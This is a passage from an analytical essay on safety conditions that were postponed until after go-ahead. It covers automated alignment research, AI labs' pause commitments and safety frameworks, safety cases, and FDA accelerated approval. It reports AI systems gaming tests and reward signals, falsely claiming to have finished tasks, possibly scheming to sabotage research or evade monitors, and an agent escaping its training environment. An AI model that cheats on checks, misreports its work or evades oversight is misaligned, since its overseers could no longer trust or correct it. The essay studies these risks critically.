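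The hope is that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the one before, so the older agents can do the research needed to align it. Repeating this process would eventually lead to an aligned superintelligence that no human could have checked directly.

### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic has tried parts of this plan. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model had to teach a stronger one. The weak model stood in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score ran from 0, if the student ended up no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

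Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But it produced no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on one of its full-scale models. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. Anthropic caught the cheating and threw out those entries. It had chosen the problem for its unusually clear score, and it acknowledged that most alignment problems are messier.

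In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader test, in which Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception, it closed 85%, while methods proposed by six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas.

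Anthropic also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, that had missed most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This was a small-scale test of the plan's second step, and it went well. But Anthropic already had human-made tests and a finished version of the stronger model to compare with. A laboratory assessing a new generation would have no finished version, and its tests might not cover the new ways that generation could go wrong.

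The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also does not test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

### Trusting AI about AI

The basic objection to the plan is that it needs a trustworthy AI to help people work out whether an AI can be trusted. If the first agents are scheming, they could sabotage the research and vouch for successors that share their aims.

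Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every agent is honest and none commits sabotage. Much of alignment research consists of judgments that have no clear test and that people tend to get wrong, such as how far an experiment on a small model applies to a large one. Training an agent on people's approval teaches it to satisfy them, so the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test" and so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested.

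Models already oversell their work. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of cases. Those conditions were extreme, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about later work that reviewers cannot follow.

Studies that are each sound can still add up to a false conclusion. Suppose ten studies each find that a new model is not scheming, and each would miss a scheming model 30% of the time (all figures here are invented). If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that would make them all miss it, the overall chance is about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. A reactor has the same problem if its backup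 generators are all in one room that can flood. Agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are especially likely to share assumptions.

Other sciences recover from such errors because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists dropped the idea when it failed. But a laboratory that wrongly concludes its superintelligence is aligned may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

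### Soares and the hard part

In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar complaint about much of the field in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expected AI to undergo a "sharp left turn", when its abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He compared this with human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people to have children, but they invented birth control once they were clever enough.

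Soares thought most plans had no answer to this. One proposal was to train AI to be truthful and then ask it whether it was plotting anything. He replied that truthfulness would be good to have, but the problem was how to instil any chosen property so that it survived the turn. Nobody knew how to build a very capable AI that would reliably make as much diamond as possible, and diamond is a much simpler idea than truth.

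Another proposal was to train a second system to read the first one's hidden knowledge and warn of deception. Soares argued that if the second system did not keep up with the first, it would stop understanding the first system, and if it did keep up, people would need some way to trust it. He described the proposal as "mostly just assuming its way out from under the hard problem". The same objection applies to an AI that does alignment research, since it has to be capable enough to understand its successor and trustworthy enough to report on it.

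The essay has weaknesses as a survey. Soares wrote most of it as dialogues with imagined versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. The argument also depends on the sharp left turn happening. Several of the people he criticized thought it unlikely and were working on the case they expected, in which training improves abilities and alignment together. Soares did not expect much more warning before the turn, so good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence against his view, which makes the view hard to test.

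Later developments offer some support to both sides. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than its predecessor and, according to Pachocki, significantly better aligned, so capability and alignment can improve together. But Pachocki also warns that current training most quickly improves what is easy to measure, and that alignment may not stay far enough ahead of intelligence. A gap between the two could therefore open gradually.

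### Starting with work that people can check

Supporters of the plan reply that the first AIs to do alignment research don't have to be superintelligent or perfectly aligned. In April 2025 Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argued for aiming first at an AI that can safely do this research as well as the top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage it even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence by themselves.

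This logic is sound and a good reason to prefer the plan to having people do all the work, but it doesn't show that either approach is possible. Carlsmith accepts that both may fail, in which case people might have to avoid building superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers.

He is most hopeful about research that experiments can check, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. The automated researchers could do a huge amount of this work, including experiments on better ways to check AI. Those methods would then help people evaluate conceptual research, such as overall strategies and arguments about dangers that nobody can yet test. People have a much poorer record of evaluating this kind of research, as centuries of disagreement in philosophy suggest.

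This does reduce the problem to an easier one, much as a cryptographer's proof can make the security of a new cipher depend on the difficulty of factoring. Anthropic's August experiment used benchmarks to test whether a method worked, so Claude could not succeed merely by sounding convincing. Anthropic also points out that giving well-specified problems to AI frees its researchers for vaguer ones that need human judgment.

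But some of the original problem remains, because somebody still has to decide whether good scores mean that the next model is safe. Carlsmith agrees that this is partly a conceptual question, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can answer it for the first automated researchers without any major new theory. If they needed a lot of AI help to answer it, that help would have to come from an AI other than the one they were validating, or the argument would be circular. The plan's supporters and critics probably disagree mainly about this, and Anthropic's experiments do not settle it because they tested only work with a clear score.

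### Whether checking is easier than producing

Another reply is that people can often recognize a good answer that they could not have found. For example, mathematicians could accept Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because they only had to vet a short statement of the result and could leave the rest to proof-checking software.

Alignment researchers can't yet state precisely what it would mean for a superintelligence to be safe, so they have no such statement to vet or give to a proof checker. They can automate some of the checking, for instance by splitting a question into smaller ones or having two AIs debate it in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments, and that existing methods don't handle answers whose errors are linked.

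Carlsmith reasonably responds that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment must already believe that people can recognize a solution. He adds that the first AI researchers would only have to work at a human level. But he acknowledges that people usually have good reason to think a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they may not have equally good evidence about an AI.

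So checking research is easier than producing it when an experiment or a proof can settle the matter. For other judgments, the reply amounts to saying that people can rely on the research provided they can tell good research from bad, which restates the problem. Companies' experience with code is not encouraging, since human reviewers have been examining less of it as AI writes more.

### Each generation vouching for the next

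The plan also asks less of any one generation, because each needs to vouch only for a slightly more capable successor. The smaller the difference between them, the better the chance of a correct assessment. But the errors accumulate over many generations, as this invented example shows:

| Chance that each assessment is right | All 5 are right | All 10 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
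| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

The table assumes that an error is permanent. People might instead discover that one generation was misaligned and return to an earlier one, or they might keep an older, trusted model to check the newer ones. Either would improve the odds, but a misaligned generation might hide its predecessor's mistake.

The chain also needs a sound beginning. People have to establish for themselves that the first agents are not scheming, since no earlier generation can help them. An advantage of the plan is that they can do this with a fairly weak system whose reasoning they can still follow. After that, each assessment has to cover whether the next generation is aligned and whether people and AI will be able to evaluate the research it produces. If they won't be able to evaluate it, the chain should stop there.

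Vouching for one generation at a time therefore makes the problem easier if each assessment is very reliable and somebody would notice a failure, but it also takes time. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate, because its results are easier to measure and its failures easier to recover from. If so, automating research would speed up capabilities more than alignment. Carlsmith thinks developers must also be willing to hold back more capable systems while alignment work catches up, which is roughly what companies promise in their safety frameworks.

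### How far the condition is met in late 2026

No leading laboratory cited here says it has met the condition. Pachocki reports real progress with Astra but says much more is needed as models become more capable. OpenAI says it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with its other research. Anthropic describes its August results only as an early sign that AI could soon take over some of the alignment training for its models.

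AISI reached the same conclusion from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) states that "alignment is not solved". Developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended, and some have failed to, including one during AISI's testing.

Because alignment is unsolved, safety depends heavily on monitoring, which usually means having another AI read an agent's actions and written reasoning so that it can stop harmful behaviour. This is a different condition, "safe provided we can catch it", and it is also getting harder to meet. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls oversight "ever more critical" while alignment remains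 unsolved.

Pachocki reports a similar decline at OpenAI, which has relied on reading its models' written reasoning. OpenAI avoids training that reasoning directly, so that training doesn't teach models to hide bad intentions. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to train. They are also getting better at controlling what they write, and can do more without writing anything. Pachocki hopes to reverse some of this decline, partly by training monitors that look inside the network.

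The decline matters especially for AI-led alignment research. In the August experiment, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the automated researchers' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. The researchers were also copies of Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared some of their blind spots. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because this model still tended to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warned that future models might not.

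## AI developers' promises to stop unless safeguards are ready

Because alignment is unsolved and monitoring is getting harder, a great deal depends on whether AI developers would hold back a model they could not make safe. Several have promised to do so. Such a promise is meant to hold a model back until safeguards are ready, but the company that makes it usually also judges whether they are, and it can rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

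### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, it will not train or release that model further until stated safeguards exist. Suppose a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. The company might promise not to release it without filters that reliably block requests for this kind of help, and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up. The company can keep working on weaker models in the meantime. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still support the same commitment.

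Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe what a good one should contain, borrowing from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under such a framework, the company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once a model passes that score. It leaves a margin for error, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly, and it pauses if its safeguards fall short of the standard.

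### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they outran the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic (2026) lists the later revisions:

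| Version | Date | Main change | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels | Made |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between rounds of tests, up from three | Kept |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold and splits the one for AI research in two | Kept |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the ASL-3 security standard | Kept, but easier to meet |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy | Dropped |
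| 3.1 | April 2026 | Says the company is free to pause whenever it thinks it should | Optional |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews, and revises a weapons threshold, among other changes | Optional |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the promise to pause but changed what would trigger it. The ASL-3 standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to stop. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called the revision minor, and stopping a skilled insider is extremely hard for any company. But Anthropic lowered the standard just before having to meet it, much as the American nuclear regulator moved its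 date for a waste repository when the old date approached.

Tests of whether a model had reached the capability level that triggers such a promise were also becoming less reliable. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risk of misalignment. The company added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that set the threshold.

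Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

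It is reasonable to argue that a developer's promise to stop should lapse once rivals get close, since one company's pause does little to reduce total risk if its rivals have equally dangerous models. But a promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and competition increases that loss, so a pledge that lasts only until rivals get close protects people mainly in the years when they need it least.

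Anthropic had also let people think the pledge was firmer than it was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any laboratory's safety promises.

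### What the current policy promises

In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. The difference is clearest for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold for this if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double speed, because two years' growth would fit into one.

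At that point, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its security, and publish the results with at least one outside review. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models were not trained with dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. This condition matters most for safety, but Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. It has made some further commitments that apply if it is confident that its relevant rivals are doing the same.

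The plans still have some value because outsiders can check them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes Anthropic's goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company set this goal in February with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and reported meeting it on 6 October. A company can grade itself on a goal like this, but missing it would not have obliged Anthropic to stop anything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

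### OpenAI's framework and the rival clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons or hacking must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development.

Under an exception in the framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's requirements for itself also depend on what its competitors do, because it offers to do more if they do.

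Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively. If each company could release any model that raised the world's risk by no more than 10% (an invented figure), ten releases in a row could multiply the risk by about 2.6 without any company breaking its rule. OpenAI's promise to announce an adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening.

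### How the frameworks scored, and what state laws add

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's framework at the time still included the promise to pause. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The frameworks were especially weak on what counts as "safe enough". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do. An if-then commitment that leaves the "then" to be worked out later has much the same weakness as the 1984 forecast of a nuclear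 waste repository.

The scores rate documents, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The criteria also come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But outsiders have little besides the documents to judge by.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes these frameworks enforceable in court. Large developers must publish one and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation under the law. The law does not specify how safe a model has to be, which gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks that are harder to violate. A company must also publish its reasons for any significant change to its framework, but once it has removed a promise to pause and explained why, it is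 no longer bound by that promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. Audits should help, because companies have so far mostly judged their own compliance.

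### OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a laboratory would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

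They suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A shared measure would make it easier to check whether the commitment's capability condition has been met, but not whether safeguards are ready, which is harder. For the first limit, OpenAI suggested looking at how well people could still follow a model's actions.

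*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI also reported that it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an AI agent got out of its isolated training environment in September. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage, at least after an incident.

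OpenAI also conceded that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). If so, "safe provided it is aligned" leaves out a condition.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

The same day, Amodei (2026) outlined a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The law would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

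He opposes a general pause, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition puts the burden of proof on the case for stopping, since Anthropic will carry on until its leaders become convinced that AI cannot be built safely. The American nuclear regulator made a similar promise about waste disposal in 1977 and remained confident through decades of missed dates.

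Anthropic acted on some of the proposals at once. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused general release of new advanced models, will try a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, and delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic thus delayed training for safety reasons nine months after removing its general promise to do so, though it has published no test that the improvements must pass before training begins.

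The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and a 60 to 90-day wait for every model improvement would delay it by about two months. All these estimates are highly uncertain. They also measure only time, and the six-week pause could be more useful than the short delay suggests if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious security weakness.

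Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. The group favors pausing AI research now and trying to negotiate one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about careful engineering without arguing for it. Mowshowitz still supports much of the proposed law, including the provision that obeying it would not protect a company from being sued.

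### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. This would put the burden of proof on developers. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI.

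The demand is correctly framed as a condition to meet before building, and neither the companies nor their investors would decide when it was met. But the statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or what evidence should persuade them. Sweden's parliament had the same problem with "absolutely safe". Some opponents would expect the condition never to be met, because researchers cannot test a superintelligence before somebody builds one. Supporters can answer that if building it is the only way to show that it is safe, that is a strong reason not to build it. They can add that researchers can learn a good deal from weaker models, as biologists can learn about mirror bacteria from separate mirror molecules.

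A ban would also have to cover every country able to build superintelligence. Otherwise it would face the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

### Who would hold each gate shut

| Promise or proposal | What has to happen first | Who decides | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to early 2026 | Safeguards match the model's safety level | Anthropic | Yes, until Anthropic removed it |
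| Anthropic's current policy | A strong argument for safety, if rivals do the same | Anthropic | Only if rivals join |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Adequate safeguards | OpenAI | Yes, with an exception for rivals' conduct |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Sufficient safeguards at each limit | Not stated | Not yet |
| Amodei's power to block | Nothing, unless the government objects | Government | No, a veto |
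| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | Government | No, a delay |
| October 2025 prohibition | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated | Yes, if governments enact it |

The two entries for Amodei's law, a veto and a waiting period, would be useful, but neither would be a gate. A veto works only if an official finds enough evidence of danger in time, whereas a gate stays shut when the evidence is missing. A waiting period gives evaluators time to find problems, but it ends on schedule whatever they have found, unless the agency extends it. Combining the two with mandatory testing would come close to a gate if the law treated a failed or inconclusive test as a refusal.

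As of late 2026, the only conditions on this list that have been in force are those that companies impose on themselves. These have sometimes worked, as OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay show. But the people who decide whether to proceed also lose by waiting, and Anthropic's experience suggests that they lose more as rivals catch up.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Whoever decided whether a developer had to stop would need a way to judge whether a model was safe enough. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and aviation use a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two.

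Engineers might claim that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. Their evidence is that they parked several on it and measured how far it bent. Their argument is that a bridge that passes this test will also carry ordinary traffic. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step in such a case. For example, somebody might object that the engineers ran the test in summer and that the steel becomes brittle in hard frost. The engineers could answer with a winter test or limit the claim to temperatures above freezing. If they do neither, the case has a hidden condition.

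It is harder to show that an AI model is safe than that a bridge is. Engineers design a bridge to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often lack a correct answer to compare its output with, and a supplier may update the model without telling the people who rely on it. In a safety case, developers can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would not try. They have mostly preferred to argue that it is unable, while that remains believable, because arguing that it would not try requires evidence of alignment.

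The AI Futures Project doubts that governments should currently rely on safety cases to pace AI, because judgments about the risk of a particular model would be so contested. It would rather governments cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to measure, but it would slow both safe and dangerous research.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need both *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed at the level of the best humans, and *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances, to cause such harm. It tested the model on substitute tasks and concluded that the model lacked one or the other.

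Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months looking for defeaters. They praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, including some possible defeaters of its own. They also found that several terms had no fixed meaning:

- **"Severe harm".** The case does not define it. Elsewhere DeepMind has described it as harm that significantly affects humanity, and said society should decide what counts.
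- **The model.** It could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and safeguards.
- **"Internal deployment".** It could mean use by a few researchers or by some 185,000 Google employees, including those who work on Android and Search.
- **How long the case lasts.** DeepMind is trying to improve some of the same abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe, so the case needs to state what would end its validity.

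The most important open assumption was that an AI could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the best humans. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under the same oversight would need similar skill. DeepMind described its support for this assumption as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model or worked examples and considered the argument an intuitive analogy.

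They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases nobody had hidden anything, and one bad change got past ordinary checks at a company whose software had wide reach.

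The CrowdStrike case is strong evidence against DeepMind's assumption, because a scheming AI with similar access might need to slip only one change past a reviewer. The Knight Capital case is weaker evidence, since its losses fall short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents that people noticed quickly. If DeepMind meant only harm on the scale of humanity, neither case would qualify and its assumption might survive. Without a definition of "severe", readers can't tell whether these cases refute the assumption.

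DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, the open terms did less harm, but then no release depended on the safety case.

Some later company documents deal with failure more directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out numbered claims about its models. One is that severe misalignment that is present in all situations and that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". Another covers what happens if that claim is wrong, and says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This includes the failure branch that the nuclear regulator left out until a court intervened. The words are loose, though. If "very unlikely" means 1% and the safeguards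 would work 75% of the time, the chance of such misalignment with nothing to stop it is 0.25%. With 5% and 55%, which fit the same words, it is 2.25%, nine times as high. (All four figures are invented.)

A safety case also has to persuade somebody who understands it. In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that companies now write safety cases under time pressure and with help from AI, so a coherent one no longer shows that any person has thought the argument through. They propose that whoever approves a model should first be required to explain the case, predict how the system will behave, and state what they do not understand and whether it matters.

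## What the cases share and how often postponed conditions are met

In all eight cases, the technology's safety depended on something that nobody had shown when the question first came up. The outcomes varied widely.

| Case | Condition | Who had to meet it | Did the go-ahead wait? | Knowledge of what failure would do | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear waste | A permanent repository opens | The federal government | No | Hardly studied before a 2012 court ruling | No repository |
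| Waste laws in Sweden and California | Sweden: a plan for safe disposal. California: a demonstrated disposal technology | Sweden: the utilities. California: the federal government | Yes | Sweden: estimated doses after the canisters fail. California: costs nobody could estimate | Sweden: accepted in 1979 on weak evidence. California: unmet |
| Reactor cooling | Water keeps covering the core | Plant owners and operators | No | Left out of the main hearings | Cooling passed its tests, but cores melted in 1979 and 2011 |
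| Engineered microbes | Bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory | The scientists who wanted to use them | Yes, for the riskier experiments | Thought to be mild, then tested in mice | Met in two years, later mostly unnecessary |
| Genetically modified crops | Growers and handlers follow the rules | Thousands of farmers, grain merchants and sprayers | No | StarLink: allergy risk uncertain. Dicamba: damage known but understated | StarLink got into food, and dicamba repeatedly damaged neighbours' crops |
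| Automated decisions | A person catches the machine's errors | Reviewers and their employers | Rarely, though Sweden ran a large trial of AI breast screening | Seldom measured | Mixed |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligence is aligned | AI developers | No, development continues | Possibly catastrophic, and impossible to test safely | Unmet |
| AI developers' promises | Safeguards are ready before stronger models | AI developers | Sometimes | Described in loose terms | Anthropic dropped its promise, but it and OpenAI have both paused some work |

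### Differences between the cases

The clearest success came where the people held up by a condition could also do the work needed to meet it, as with the biologists who needed a weakened host. Sweden's utilities were in a similar position, but California's utilities had to rely on the federal government, which loses little when California goes without a reactor.

A penalty for missing a deadline helps only if whoever is responsible for meeting the condition pays it. The US Energy Department missed its deadline for collecting spent fuel, but the compensation came from a general fund for legal claims rather than the department's own budget.

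Pressure to meet a condition can also lead people to lower the standard, as happened in Sweden while finished reactors sat idle and at Anthropic shortly before a model release. Lowering a standard quietly is harder when the condition is a number that other people can check, such as how many weakened bacteria survived in a laboratory, than when it is a phrase like "reasonable assurance" or "absolutely safe".

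A precise condition can still be too narrow. Reactor fuel had a temperature limit, for example, but the limit barely addressed the risk of operators turning the cooling off, which they did.

These patterns are plausible, but eight chosen cases cannot establish how often such conditions are met. Failures that lead to lawsuits and inquiries leave better records than quiet successes, so they are easier to find. The cases also overlap, since two depend on the same American repository and two on progress in AI safety. Even with eight independent cases drawn at random, half of which had met their condition, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

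### Drugs sold before the confirming trial

Drug regulation provides a much larger sample. A patient with advanced cancer may die before a trial can show whether a new drug prolongs life. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore been able to grant *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases based on a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company can sell the drug while it runs a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether the benefit is real. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

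The condition here is about benefit, but it also affects safety, because many cancer drugs are toxic and one that doesn't work leaves patients with only the side effects.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 129 such approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting a drug separately for each use. The 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 had more than five years of follow-up:

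| Status | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still waiting, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

Only 20 of the 46 (43%) met the researchers' standard by showing in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. By the FDA's standard, conversion to regular approval, 29 (63%) succeeded, or 74% excluding the seven undecided cases. At least nine approvals therefore became regular without confirmatory evidence of either benefit.

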